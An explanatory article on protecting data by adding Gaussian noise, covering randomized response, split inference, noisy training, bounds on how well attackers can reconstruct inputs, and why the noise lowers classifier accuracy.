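# Privacy by added noise in machine learning: what it costs in accuracy and why the receiver cannot undo it

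## What does it mean to protect data by adding noise?

Noise-addition methods protect private data by changing the numbers by random amounts, called noise, before the person, device or organisation holding them shares them. The noise should be large enough to hide what is particular to one person and small enough that the numbers still serve their purpose. Statisticians developed the idea for surveys and published tables. Machine-learning engineers now use it to hide what a user sends to an online model and to stop a trained model from revealing its training records.

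In its simplest form the method is one addition. A sender holds an input x, which may be a salary, the brightness of a pixel, or a long list of such numbers. The sender draws a random number n from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on zero and releases

y = x + n

If x is a list, each entry gets its own draw. The standard deviation of the bell curve, σ, is the noise level, and σ² is the noise variance. About two thirds of all draws land within σ of zero. *Utilizing Noise Addition for Data Privacy, an Overview* (Mivule, 2013) compares the data with the noise using the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), a measure from electronics that divides the variance of the data by the variance of the noise.

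Two parties then work with the same y. The receiver uses it for an agreed task, such as sorting a message or recognising a spoken command, while the attacker tries to recover x from it. They may be the same company, which does the task it promised but also tries to learn x.

The example used throughout is a device that computes one number, a feature x, from a person's data. People fall into two equally common classes, and x averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other. Within each class, x follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. So x = c + d, where c is the class (+1 or −1) and d is the person's own deviation from the class average. The task is to identify c while keeping d private.

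For example, a person in the +1 class with a deviation of d = 0.6 has x = 1.6. The device sets σ = 1, draws n = −0.9, and sends y = 0.7. The receiver sees a positive number and correctly guesses the +1 class. An attacker, even if told the class, can work out only that d + n = −0.3. The person could be slightly below the class average with almost no noise added, or well above it with a large negative amount added. The simplest guess, d = −0.3, assumes no noise and has the wrong sign.

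### From a spinner to a database

Protecting data by adding noise is older than machine learning. People often lie to interviewers about embarrassing things or refuse to answer, and *Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed a survey method that requires them to reveal less. Each respondent gets a spinner that points to group "A" with probability p and to group "B" otherwise. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it pointed to their own group. The interviewer hears yes or no but never learns where the spinner stopped.

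One answer reveals little about a respondent, but because the interviewer knows p, many answers together give an estimate of the share π of the population that belongs to group A. The expected share of yes answers is πp + (1 − π)(1 − p). If p = 0.75 and 400 of 1,000 people say yes, then 0.25 + 0.5π = 0.4, which gives an estimate of π = 0.3. A single yes raises the probability that the respondent belongs to group A from 30% to about 56%, so it leaks some information but is far from proof. At p = 1/2 the answers carry no information about group membership, and at p = 1 the method is the same as asking the question directly.

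Warner also calculated how much precision the noise loses. With the population evenly divided and p = 0.75, a survey needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 truthful direct answers. Randomised answers can still be more accurate when some people would lie if asked directly. In one of Warner's calculated cases, 60% of the population belongs to group A, the sample is 1,000, and one in ten members of group A lies when asked directly. Randomised answers at p = 0.7 then have only 40% of the direct survey's mean squared error, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from lying. The comparison assumes that everyone tells the truth once the spinner protects them, which Warner left for field trials to test.

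*Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Agrawal and Srikant, 2000) applied the same approach to numbers in a database. Each user sends a company x + r in place of the true value x, where r is random. The company wants to train a decision tree, a classifier made of yes-or-no tests such as "salary below 50,000". Training the tree requires only the distribution of salaries in each class, and the paper showed how to recover that from the noisy values.

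Their procedure uses the one thing the company does know, the distribution of the noise. Call its density g, and let f be the current guess at the density of the true values. The first guess is flat. For each noisy value yᵢ, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the true value was a, under the current guess. Averaging over all N people gives a better guess:

f_new(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ g(yᵢ − a) f(a) / ∫ g(yᵢ − z) f(z) dz ]

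The company repeats this until the guess stops changing. In one test, Agrawal and Srikant added noise to a plateau-shaped distribution and one with triangular peaks until neither was recognisable. The procedure recovered both shapes, but the individual values stayed noisy.

Agrawal and Srikant measured privacy as the width of the interval that holds the true value with 95% confidence, which for Gaussian noise is 3.92σ. Privacy was 100% when that interval was as wide as the attribute's whole range. Salaries in their synthetic data ran from 20,000 to 150,000, so 100% privacy meant a σ of about 33,000. They trained decision trees on 100,000 records and tested them on 5,000. At 25% and 50% privacy, the trees were nearly as accurate as one trained on clean data. At 100%, accuracy fell by up to 5 percentage points on three of the five classification problems and by up to 15 on the other two. The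 drop was larger on those two because the correct class changed at salary steps of 25,000, and noise with a σ of about 33,000 blurs steps that narrow.

This result is strong, but it was obtained under favorable conditions, with plentiful synthetic data and trees that used only nine attributes. The interval also accounts only for the noise. An attacker who has recovered the distribution of salaries knows which true values are common, and can sometimes guess better than the interval suggests.

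### Where the noise enters, and whom the person must trust

In both schemes, each person blurs their own raw input and doesn't have to trust anyone else. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a guide from the US standards agency, calls this the local model. Thieves who break into the company's server find only noisy data. Google and Apple have both collected usage statistics this way. The drawback is the amount of noise, because each person adds noise separately. Apple's emoji counts, for instance, are useful only for the most popular emojis.

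Adding noise to the raw input can also protect people who use a finished model. Tian and Tandon (2024), in *Inference Privacy*, point out that most research has focused on protecting the people whose records trained a model and has paid less attention to those who query it. They add noise either to the query or to the model's answer before the user passes it on, and find that stronger privacy often makes the answers less useful.

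A decision tree trained on noisy records still needs a clean record to classify, and the user does not want to send one. Agrawal and Srikant solved this by sending the tree to the user's machine and running it there. This works for a tree, but large language models are still hard to run on small devices, as Fan (2026) notes in *What Does the Server See?*, so engineers divide the model in two. In split inference, the device runs the first layers and sends the server an embedding, which is the list of numbers those layers produce from the input. The server runs the remaining layers. The feature in the running example could be one entry in this list.

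In split inference, a person's device sends a server an embedding instead of the raw input. The embedding looks like gibberish to a person, and *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) says that keeping the raw input from the server gives "a certain level of privacy preservation". That protection can be weak, since Fan reconstructed users' inputs from embeddings with high fidelity even when the device had added Gaussian noise. *InfoDecom* (2025), a defence for split inference, assumes a server that completes the inference correctly but may also try to reconstruct the input from what it received. The person trusts only the device, which adds the noise to the embedding before sending it. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) describes adding noise as a widely adopted defence that inevitably reduces accuracy.

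Noise can also be added during training. A model learns from small batches of records. For each batch, the training program computes a gradient, the list of small changes to the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce its errors on that batch, and then changes the parameters accordingly. In gradient perturbation, the program first limits the size of the gradient and then adds Gaussian noise to it. The noise hides each record's influence from anyone who later gets the model, but not from the party that runs the training, because that party holds the clean records. *Secure Machine Learning over Relational Data* (2021) describes a scheme that avoids trusting one party with the records. Two parties train on encrypted shares of the data, so neither learns anything until they reveal the finished model, and the gradient noise limits what someone could learn about the records from that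 model. If phones compute the gradients and send them to a server, the noise has to be added before the gradients leave the phone, because attackers have rebuilt training inputs from gradients.

Last, an organisation can collect clean data, compute a result and add noise only to the result, which NIST calls the central model. The result might be a table of statistics, a model's predictions or the finished model's parameters. Everyone whose data is included has to trust the organisation not to look at it, share it or get hacked. But the noise can be much smaller, because it is added once to the total instead of once for each person. NIST also describes a compromise between the two models, in which each person adds a little noise and sends their data through partly trusted "shufflers", which add a little more and pass the data on in batches.

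*How to DP-fy ML* (2023) is a practical guide to differential privacy (DP), the formal guarantee that bounds how much one person's data can change any output. Its rule of thumb is that noise reduces accuracy least when added to the model's predictions, provided there are few of them, and most when added to the raw data. But the options that preserve more accuracy also require people to trust someone else with their data before noise is added.

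The best-known results protected by added noise are official statistics, such as those the US Census Bureau published from the 2020 Census. On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department banned the practice in all new Census Bureau products, effective immediately, according to Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) attributes the ban to concern that noise made the figures less accurate and less trustworthy. The bureau can now protect data only by coarsening it, such as by grouping ages into ranges, or, as a last resort, by withholding figures. Both methods lose information, and Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University told Aspen Public Radio (2026) that data on neighbourhoods and rural communities might go unpublished.

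Agrawal and Srikant had considered the same alternative, in which users report only a range. They decided against it because a wide range gives every value inside it the same label, which they expected to hurt a model more than noise that gave equal privacy. Their case concerned individual records and a trained classifier, so it does not settle what is best for a census table, but it does show that protecting data without noise can also reduce accuracy.

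### What a fixed noise level is

Wherever the noise is added, someone has to choose its level, σ. If the level is fixed, the sender chooses it once, before releasing any data, and uses it for every input and every receiver. A receiver who needs only the class then gets data as blurred as one who needs fine detail. In Tian and Tandon's scheme, by contrast, the user can ask for wider protection for a more sensitive input, and the noise depends on that choice.

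In the running example, the device keeps the noise level fixed at σ = 1 but draws new noise each time it sends a value. If it sends x = 1.6 today, it may draw −0.9 and release 0.7; if it sends the same x tomorrow, it may draw +0.7 and release 2.3. It transmits neither draw and has no reason to store them. The noise level need not be secret. Warner's interviewer had to know p, Agrawal and Srikant's company had to know the noise distribution, and *Secure Machine Learning over Relational Data* treats the parameters that determine σ as public knowledge. The receiver does not know the particular number the device added to produce a given y.

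*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) shows the difference between level and draw, though it uses noise for another purpose, to make image classifiers harder to fool with tiny changes to a picture. Training keeps the noise level, measured by its variance, fixed and uses one draw for each training example. At prediction time, the classifier processes the same picture under many draws, all at the same level, and averages the scores.

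Keeping the noise level fixed is different from reusing the same noise. If the device drew n = −0.9 once and added it to every number it sent, the level would still be 1, but anyone could cancel the noise by subtracting one release from another.

Agrawal and Srikant use "fix" in another sense when they write "We fix the perturbation of an entity." They mean that a user who has once answered 0.7 for a given value keeps answering 0.7 for that value, while a different value gets its own draw. A snooper who asks a hundred times gets the same answer every time and learns nothing after the first. If the user drew fresh noise for each reply, the snooper could average the hundred replies and come close to the true value. From here on, the noise level is fixed and each release gets a fresh draw. The level determines how blurred each release is, but how much an attacker learns in total also depends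 on how often the same x is released.

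## How does the variance of the noise determine how much leaks?

Adding more noise reduces the leak, but by how much depends on how one measures leakage. Researchers who study Gaussian noise mostly use three measures. Mutual information is the number of bits that a release carries about the input. Reconstruction error is how far off the best attacker's estimate is on average. Fisher information describes how quickly the distribution of possible releases changes as the input changes. Engineers use Fisher information because they can compute it for a neural network and derive from it a lower bound on the attacker's error.

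In the running example, an attacker who already knows the person's class is left with d + n. Because d has variance 1, the SNR is 1/σ². An attacker who does not know the class has less information and cannot do better, so the figures below may overstate how much leaks to that attacker.

### Bits of information

Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing the release reduces uncertainty about the input. One bit is the information gained by learning the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the mutual information is zero, the release is statistically independent of the input.

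For bell curves the calculation is short. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a bell curve with variance v is ½ log₂(2πe·v) bits. Without knowing d, the attacker faces a quantity d + n whose variance is 1 + σ². Someone who knew d would be uncertain only about the noise, whose variance is σ². The mutual information I is the difference:

I = ½ log₂(2πe(1 + σ²)) − ½ log₂(2πe·σ²) = ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) = ½ log₂(1 + SNR)

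At σ = 1 this is half a bit. When the noise is much smaller than the spread of the data, it hides only the last digits, and doubling σ reduces the leakage by about one bit, for example from 3.33 bits at σ = 0.1 to 2.35 bits at σ = 0.2. When the noise is larger than the spread of the data, the leakage is roughly 0.72/σ² bits, which is inversely proportional to the noise variance, so doubling σ cuts it to about a quarter.

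### The attacker's smallest possible error

Half a bit does not tell the person how close an attacker can get to d. The attacker's best estimate, if it wants the smallest average squared error, is the average of all the values d could have, weighted by how probable each is given the release. With bell curves this comes to

estimate = (d + n)/(1 + σ²)

The attacker estimates d by shrinking d + n towards zero, the average deviation, because a large d + n is probably large partly by chance. In the earlier example, where d = 0.6 and n = −0.9, the attacker sees −0.3 and at σ = 1 estimates −0.15. In general, the estimate differs from d by (σ²d − n)/(1 + σ²). Squaring this difference and averaging over people and noise draws gives the smallest possible reconstruction error, σ²/(1 + σ²).

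An attacker who never saw the release would guess zero for everyone and have an average squared error of 1, so the best attack's error is at most 1.

| Noise level σ | SNR | Mutual information (bits) | Smallest reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.9 |

At σ = 3 the attacker's error is only 10% lower than that of someone who knows nothing about this person. Each of the two columns on the right can be computed from the other, since the error equals 2^(−2I). Each additional bit of leakage cuts the attacker's error to a quarter.

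That exact formula needs bell curves, but a link between the two measures does not. Guo, Shamai and Verdú, in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, proved that for any input with variance 1, whatever the shape of its distribution, Gaussian noise gives

dI/dSNR = ½ × (smallest reconstruction error)

with I in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. Their main proof adds the noise in two steps. The first step stops slightly short of the full noise, so the SNR is higher by a tiny amount δ, and the second step adds the rest. Now suppose someone holds the noisier version and then receives the cleaner one. The cleaner version is worth very little extra, and for such faint signals the shape of the distribution stops mattering: the information gained is δ/2 times the variance of whatever the person still does not know. That remaining variance is the smallest reconstruction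 error.

In the running example the error is 1/(1 + SNR), and integrating half of it from zero to the SNR in use gives ½ ln(1 + SNR), the same mutual information as before. The identity also means that leakage grows fastest, per unit of SNR, while the attacker still knows little. No attack can have less than the smallest possible error, so integrating half of a real attack's error over the same range gives an upper limit on the mutual information.

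*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) uses the theory of lossy compression to go the other way, from bits to error. An attacker's estimate is a compressed copy made from only the leaked bits, so it cannot be very accurate when few bits leak. For a single number with entropy h, the average squared error is at least 2^(2(h − I))/(2πe), where I is the number of bits leaked. For a bell curve with variance 1, this bound reduces to 2^(−2I) and is exact. For other distributions, the error can be higher than the bound.

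Bourne and Allison apply this to a model trained with noisy gradients. The attacker sees every update to the model and knows every other training record and the distribution the records came from. Before training starts, they compute an upper limit on I from the noise and the share of records in each batch. They report the attacker's root-mean-square error as a fraction of the lowest error it could achieve without the model. In the running example, this fraction is 0.71, 0.89 and 0.95 at σ = 1, 2 and 3. On four sets of images, their minimum for pixel error reached only 0.87 to 0.91 when nothing leaked, where the true value is 1. The gap arises mostly because images don't follow a bell curve, so their figures somewhat understate the protection.

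Mutual information is harder to compute directly. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025) describes this computation as intractable for high-dimensional data, which includes most images and embeddings. This is the main reason work on split inference turned to Fisher information.

### Fisher information and the Cramér-Rao bound

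If two slightly different inputs produce almost the same range of likely releases, a release reveals little about which input it came from. Fisher information measures how fast the two ranges separate as the inputs move apart. It is the average squared slope of the logarithm of the release's probability density with respect to the input. For y = x + n, that slope is n/σ², and its average square is σ²/σ⁴ = 1/σ². At σ = 1, 2 and 3, the Fisher information is 1, 0.25 and 0.11, the same as the SNR in this example.

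A device in split inference adds the noise after its encoder, the layers that turn the input into an embedding. How much the encoder amplifies a change in the input then matters as much as σ does. The Jacobian J is a table of these amplifications, with one row for each entry of the embedding and one column for each entry of the input. The Fisher information becomes a matrix:

Fisher information = JᵀJ/σ²

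Fisher information has a value for each direction, meaning each combination of input entries that can change together, such as the overall brightness of a picture. Suppose the noise has σ = 1. If the encoder stretches changes in one direction tenfold, the noise blurs that direction only as much as noise with σ = 0.1 would blur the raw input, and the Fisher information is 100. If the encoder shrinks another direction tenfold, the noise acts like σ = 10 on the raw input, and the Fisher information is 0.01. Two devices with the same noise level can therefore leak very different amounts if their encoders differ.

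*Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* (Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten, 2021) proposes Fisher information as a measure of what a trained model reveals about individual training records. Nothing done to a release afterwards can raise its Fisher information. The Fisher information of separate releases adds up, so a hundred releases of the same x with fresh draws of noise at σ = 1 have a total of 100, the same as one release at σ = 0.1, which is why the snooper gains by averaging a hundred replies.

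The Cramér-Rao bound, a classical result in statistics, sets a minimum error for an unbiased attacker, one whose estimates for a given input would average out to the true value over many noise draws. The attacker's average squared error is at least 1 divided by the Fisher information. In the running example this minimum is σ², and an attacker who uses d + n as the estimate of d is unbiased and has exactly that error.

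Good attackers deliberately accept bias to reduce their total error, so the Cramér-Rao bound for unbiased attackers does not limit them. At σ = 3 that bound is 9, but an attacker who ignores the release and always answers zero has an error of 1, and the best attacker has an error of 0.9. Hannun and colleagues knew that attackers could accept some bias in return for less variance, but wrote that this would not reduce the total error when estimating a single number. It does reduce the error when the attacker has a prior. In the running example at σ = 1, an attacker who halves d + n has an average error of 0.5, compared with 1 for an attacker who does not.

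This problem has affected published results. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, split the attacker's error into variance and squared bias. The version of their bound that an engineer can compute without knowing the attack assumes zero bias. They applied it to 784-pixel images with brightness from 0 to 1 and marked an error of 1 as perfect privacy. The minimum error they calculated was above 1 for every image. But Bourne and Allison point out that an attacker who guesses 0.5 for every pixel, without looking at the model, is never off by more than 0.5, so the squared error is at most 0.25.

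The measure that Deng and colleagues propose has the same weakness. They convert Fisher information into an entropy by assuming that the strongest attacker is unbiased and that its errors are as small as the Cramér-Rao bound allows. For a single number with added noise, the minimum error is again σ². They suggest that others could extend the measure to biased attackers with a technique from earlier work, described below.

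### Adding the prior

Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, repaired the bound with the van Trees inequality, a version of Cramér-Rao that averages over the likely inputs and covers every attacker, biased or not. It counts the prior as a second source of information. The prior's own Fisher information is the average squared slope of the logarithm of the density of inputs. It is large when inputs cluster tightly and are easy to guess, and for a bell curve it is 1 divided by the variance. Write F for the average Fisher information per input entry from the release, and P for the average from the prior. Then

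average squared error per entry ≥ 1/(F + P)

With no prior information (P = 0), this is the Cramér-Rao bound. With no release (F = 0), it is 1/P, a minimum for an attacker who has only the prior. In the running example F = 1/σ² and P = 1, so the bound is

1/(1/σ² + 1) = σ²/(1 + σ²)

This is exactly the smallest reconstruction error found above, at every noise level.

Maeng and colleagues first tested the bound on artificial lists of 784 numbers, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. An encoder mixed each list at random into 10,000 numbers, then added noise. The error of an unbiased attack closely matched the Cramér-Rao bound. An attack that used the prior had an error below the Cramér-Rao bound, but never below the new bound. As the noise grew, that attack's error settled at the variance of the data, as expected when the attacker is guessing from the prior alone.

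The inequality assumes that inputs have a smooth distribution, but pictures stored as whole-number brightness values don't. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the data is enough to satisfy the conditions, according to *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* (2024). Maeng and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the pictures before encoding them, so strictly the bound applies to the noisy pictures and not the originals. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), it held against both an unbiased attack and a neural network trained to undo the encoder. When the standard deviation was only 0.01 on CIFAR-10, an attack's reconstruction error fell below the bound. Maeng and colleagues suspected that their estimate of the prior had failed, because natural pictures occupy a thin slice of all possible pixel combinations and the density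 changes abruptly at its edge. They recommend treating the bound as a guideline whenever the prior is estimated.

Even as a guideline, 1/F tracked what attackers could recover. In one test, an attacker tried to reconstruct a sentence from the early layers of DistilBERT, a small language model. With 1/F at 0.00001, the attacker recovered "it's a charming and often affecting journey" in full. At 1, the attacker recovered only fragments such as "often affecting journey", and at 10 the output was nonsense. Maeng and colleagues then used F to set the noise in a split-inference system, whose accuracy depended heavily on how they trained the encoder.

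### When some directions leak more than others

F is an average over all directions, and an average can be badly misleading. Take the encoder described above, which has Fisher information of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in the other, and suppose the input follows a bell curve with variance 1 in each. The 2023 bound averages the Fisher information before inverting it:

1/((100 + 0.01)/2 + 1) ≈ 0.02

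This suggests that an attacker might recover the input almost perfectly. But the attacker learns almost nothing about the weak direction. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, invert each direction separately and then average:

½ × (1/(100 + 1) + 1/(0.01 + 1)) = ½ × (0.01 + 0.99) = 0.5

The 2023 bound takes the inverse of the trace (the sum over all directions), while the 2026 bound takes the trace of the inverse. The two bounds are equal when the encoder and the prior are the same in every direction. Otherwise the 2026 bound is higher. In this example it is exact, because an attacker who shrinks its estimate in each direction by the right amount has an average error of 0.5.

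This release has the same average error, 0.5, as the running example at σ = 1, but it leaks more. The attacker recovers the strong direction almost exactly, with an error of 0.01. If the fact the person wants to hide lies in that direction, the high error in the other one does not protect it. Measured by mutual information, this release leaks about 3.3 bits, while two numbers released with σ = 1 leak one bit in total.

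Treating directions separately can also give a bound above zero when the device adds no noise. As σ falls to zero, the Fisher information in any direction that the encoder keeps grows without limit, and that direction's share of the error disappears. But if the encoder discards a direction, the Fisher information there is zero at any noise level, and the attacker still has to guess from the prior. If the encoder in the example dropped the weak direction instead of shrinking it, the bound without noise would be ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5, while the 2023 bound would be zero. Discarding a direction gives little protection if inputs hardly vary in it, because the attacker can guess the value from the prior.

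This result holds only if the encoder discards a direction completely, and discards the same direction for every input. If the encoder shrinks a direction tenfold and adds no noise, an attacker who knows the encoder can multiply by ten and recover it exactly, so the bound is again zero. A deep network may lose different details of different pictures, but the bound does not count this loss.

Hwang and colleagues tested the bounds on artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some of their encoders were random matrices, and others were the first layers of an image classifier. They ran two kinds of attack. One searched for a picture that would produce the observed embedding and was likely under an image generator's model of typical pictures. The other trained a neural network to turn embeddings back into pictures. No attack got below the bounds at their standard settings, with or without noise.

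The bound was fairly tight for random matrices, and it rose sharply once the embedding had fewer entries than the picture had pixels, while the 2023 bound stayed close to zero. For deeper trained layers, the attackers' error was well above the bound. This could mean that the bound does not capture all the protection from deep layers or that the attacks were too weak to exploit what leaked, and the tests do not show which. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, each measured error was an average over only 16 pictures, so the results are good evidence that the bounds hold on average but not that they hold for each picture.

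The bounds without noise were more fragile. Fisher information estimated from sample pictures is rarely exactly zero, so Hwang and colleagues counted a direction as discarded if its value was less than 0.0001 times the largest one. When they raised the threshold to 0.01, attackers beat the bounds. At that threshold, a direction can count as discarded even though a release without noise would reveal it exactly. The weak direction in the two-direction example is one such case, because its value is 10,000 times smaller than the strong one's.

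### What an average error can hide

All of these minimum errors are averages over people. In the running example at σ = 1, the attacker halves what it sees, and its average squared error for a person with deviation d is (d/2)² + 0.25. This is 0.25 for someone exactly at the class average and 1.25 for someone with d = 2. The overall average is 0.5, but the attacker does much better on people near the class average. Maeng and colleagues explain that some averaging is unavoidable, because for any single input, an attack that always guesses that input has no error on it and fails only on other inputs.

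Mutual information has a similar weakness. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, give an example with a random secret, here taken to be 64 bits long. The first system reveals the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise outputs a constant. The second always reveals the first 9 bits. The mutual information is 8.17 bits for the first system and 9 bits for the second, so the first is slightly safer by this measure. Yet an attacker has a 1 in 8 chance of guessing the whole secret from the first system's output, compared with about 1 in 36 quadrillion from the second's.

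Reconstruction error can be even more misleading. In another of their examples, a system flips a coin and releases either the secret bits or all of them inverted. The attacker's best estimate of each bit is no better than chance, so the average error is as high as it can be, but the attacker needs only two guesses to find the entire secret. Similarly, if someone releases the size of d but not its sign, the estimate with the smallest squared error is zero, as if nothing had leaked. Issa and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the largest factor by which a release can raise the chance of guessing any feature of the secret. Differential privacy, whose privacy budget ε also limits how far the odds can shift, is stricter still because it covers the worst case instead of an average.

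Squared error also does not always measure harm. An error in kilograms has a plain meaning for a patient's weight, but the squared error of a reconstructed picture may not. On MNIST, an attacker can get a reasonably low error by drawing pale squiggles on a black background without recovering anything about the particular digit. Hwang and colleagues averaged all the training pictures of each digit and found that the average often closely resembled an individual picture, particularly for 0, 1 and 7. Someone who knows only which of the ten digits a picture shows, which takes 3.3 bits, can therefore produce a reasonable copy. An encoder that lets the server recognise the digit has to leak those 3.3 bits, so no noise level can prevent this while keeping the classifier accurate. In CIFAR-10, by contrast, cats vary so much that an average cat picture does not look like any one of them.

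To make the numbers easier to compare, Hwang and colleagues take the natural logarithm of the ceiling divided by the bound, where the ceiling is what the bound would be if nothing leaked. In the running example this value is 0.69 at σ = 1 and 0.11 at σ = 3. On CIFAR-10, attacks recovered little that was meaningful once this value fell below 0.01, but on MNIST some digits were still recognisable at 0.005. The value is per pixel, so a small leak can add up over a whole picture. If a picture were 784 independent numbers from a bell curve that all leaked equally, 0.005 per pixel would amount to about 2.8 bits, close to what it takes to identify the digit. Hwang and colleagues also derived bounds for LPIPS, a score that compares pictures by the features an image-recognition network finds in them. These bounds also held, but they were looser and barely changed as the embedding shrank.

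Finally, the bound depends on an estimate of the prior. If an engineer underestimates how much attackers know about typical inputs, P is too small and the bound is too high, which makes the system look safer than it is. Hwang and colleagues estimated the prior with diffusion models, image generators that have learned to remove noise from pictures. They then checked whether the prior's Fisher information was at least 1 divided by the variance of the data in every direction, as it mathematically must be. Their estimate did not meet this requirement in some directions, though it failed less often and by less than the method from 2023.

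Bourne and Allison use a sample of pictures to calculate a minimum for the entropy of the data that holds with 95% confidence. They use this minimum in their bound instead of a single best estimate. This makes the bound somewhat looser, but an error from too small a sample is then unlikely to exaggerate the protection.

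## Why does the noise lower accuracy?

Noise lowers accuracy because it makes people from different classes look more alike. In the running example, the receiver's best rule is to guess the +1 class when y is positive and the −1 class when y is negative. For a person in the +1 class, y averages 1 and has variance 1 + σ², where the 1 comes from the person's own deviation and the σ² from the noise. The guess is right whenever y lands above zero, which happens with probability

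accuracy = Φ(1/√(1 + σ²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. By symmetry, the formula also holds for the −1 class. Accuracy is 84.1% even without noise, because the classes overlap in clean data. It falls to 76.0% at σ = 1, 67.3% at σ = 2 and 62.4% at σ = 3. Random guessing would give 50%. No rule that uses only y can be more accurate than this one, because it already picks the more probable class for every value of y.

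### When the task survives the noise

At σ = 3 the receiver learns little from one feature, but most inputs have many. Suppose the device sends 25 features, each with the same class average but its own independent deviation and noise draw. When the receiver averages them, the result is still centred on the average for the person's class, but its variance is 25 times smaller, so accuracy becomes Φ(5/√(1 + σ²)).

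| Noise level σ | Accuracy with one feature | Accuracy with 25 features | Smallest reconstruction error for each deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | over 99.99% | 0 |
| 1 | 76.0% | 99.98% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 67.3% | 98.7% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 62.4% | 94.3% | 0.9 |

At σ = 3, the receiver gets the class right 94.3% of the time, while the attacker's error on each deviation is 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. The small amounts of information leaked about each deviation add up to about 1.9 bits across all 25. The number of features the receiver needs grows in proportion to 1 + σ², so ten features at σ = 3 give the same accuracy as one feature without noise.

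This works because the 25 features have only the class in common, so averaging cancels the deviations along with the noise. If the device instead sent the same x 25 times with fresh noise, it would repeat the deviation d too, and averaging would recover x itself. The receiver's accuracy would reach only 80.4%, and the attacker's error on d would drop from 0.9 to 0.26.

Pictures contain a lot of redundancy because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) compares a photograph at 56 × 56 pixels and at 224 × 224, both with noise of σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The larger version stays recognisable under more noise. It has 16 pixels for each one in the smaller version, and averaging each block of 16 cuts the noise level to a quarter. An attacker can do the same averaging, so the larger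 picture also reveals more.

The cost of a given noise level also depends on how far apart the classes are and how tightly each one clusters. Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, measure how separable two bell-curve classes are by

(distance between class averages)² / (8 × (variance within a class + noise variance))

The error of the best possible classifier shrinks roughly exponentially as this number grows. The same noise can affect two groups of people very differently. In one example, adding noise of variance 1 lowers the best possible accuracy from 99.97% to 99.92% for one group and from 99.87% to 92.6% for the other, whose classes lie closer together but cluster more tightly. In another example, the same noise narrows the accuracy gap between the groups from 18 points to 7, but only because the more accurate group loses more.

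### Mismatch and lost information

These figures assume that the receiver uses the best rule for noisy data. Many receivers instead use a model trained on clean data, which can do much worse.

Suppose the device sends two features. The first averages +0.1 or −0.1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. The second is the feature from the running example. On clean data the first feature identifies the class almost perfectly, so a trained model gives it about 1,000 times the weight of the second. If the device then adds noise with σ = 1 to both, the first feature becomes nearly useless, but the model still relies on it and classifies 54.0% of inputs correctly. A model retrained on noisy data relies mostly on the second feature and gets 76.2%.

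So accuracy falls by 46 points for two reasons. About 22 points are lost to mismatch, because the model's rule does not suit the data it now receives. Retraining repairs this loss, and denoising can repair some or all of it. The other 24 points are lost because the noise removed information, which the receiver cannot recover by any processing of y.

Much of the evidence on how image classifiers cope with Gaussian noise comes from work on randomised smoothing, the defence against tiny changes described earlier. In this work, the prediction is a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. A person who wants privacy sends only one noisy copy, so the receiver would often get lower accuracy than these votes give.

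Cohen and colleagues explained why a classifier trained on clean pictures fails on noisy ones. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Noise with σ = 0.25 changes each number slightly, but together the changes move the picture a distance of about 97, and almost never much less. Noisy pictures therefore lie in a region with virtually no clean pictures, so the classifier's training included nothing like them. Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by adding noise to the training pictures too.

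Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, measured how much of the lost accuracy a receiver can recover without changing the classifier. They tested ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. At σ = 0.25, the unmodified classifier got 12% right, even with voting. Adding a denoiser in front of it raised this to 60%, or 56% if the denoiser was designed without seeing inside the classifier. A version of the classifier trained on noisy pictures got 70%. At least 58 points of the loss therefore came from the mismatch between the clean pictures the original classifier was trained on and the noisy ones it was given.

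The denoiser that restores a picture most faithfully may not be the best for the task. Salman and colleagues trained some denoisers only to match the clean picture pixel by pixel, and tuned others to preserve the classifier's answer. The tuned ones left strange artefacts in the pictures but led to better classification.

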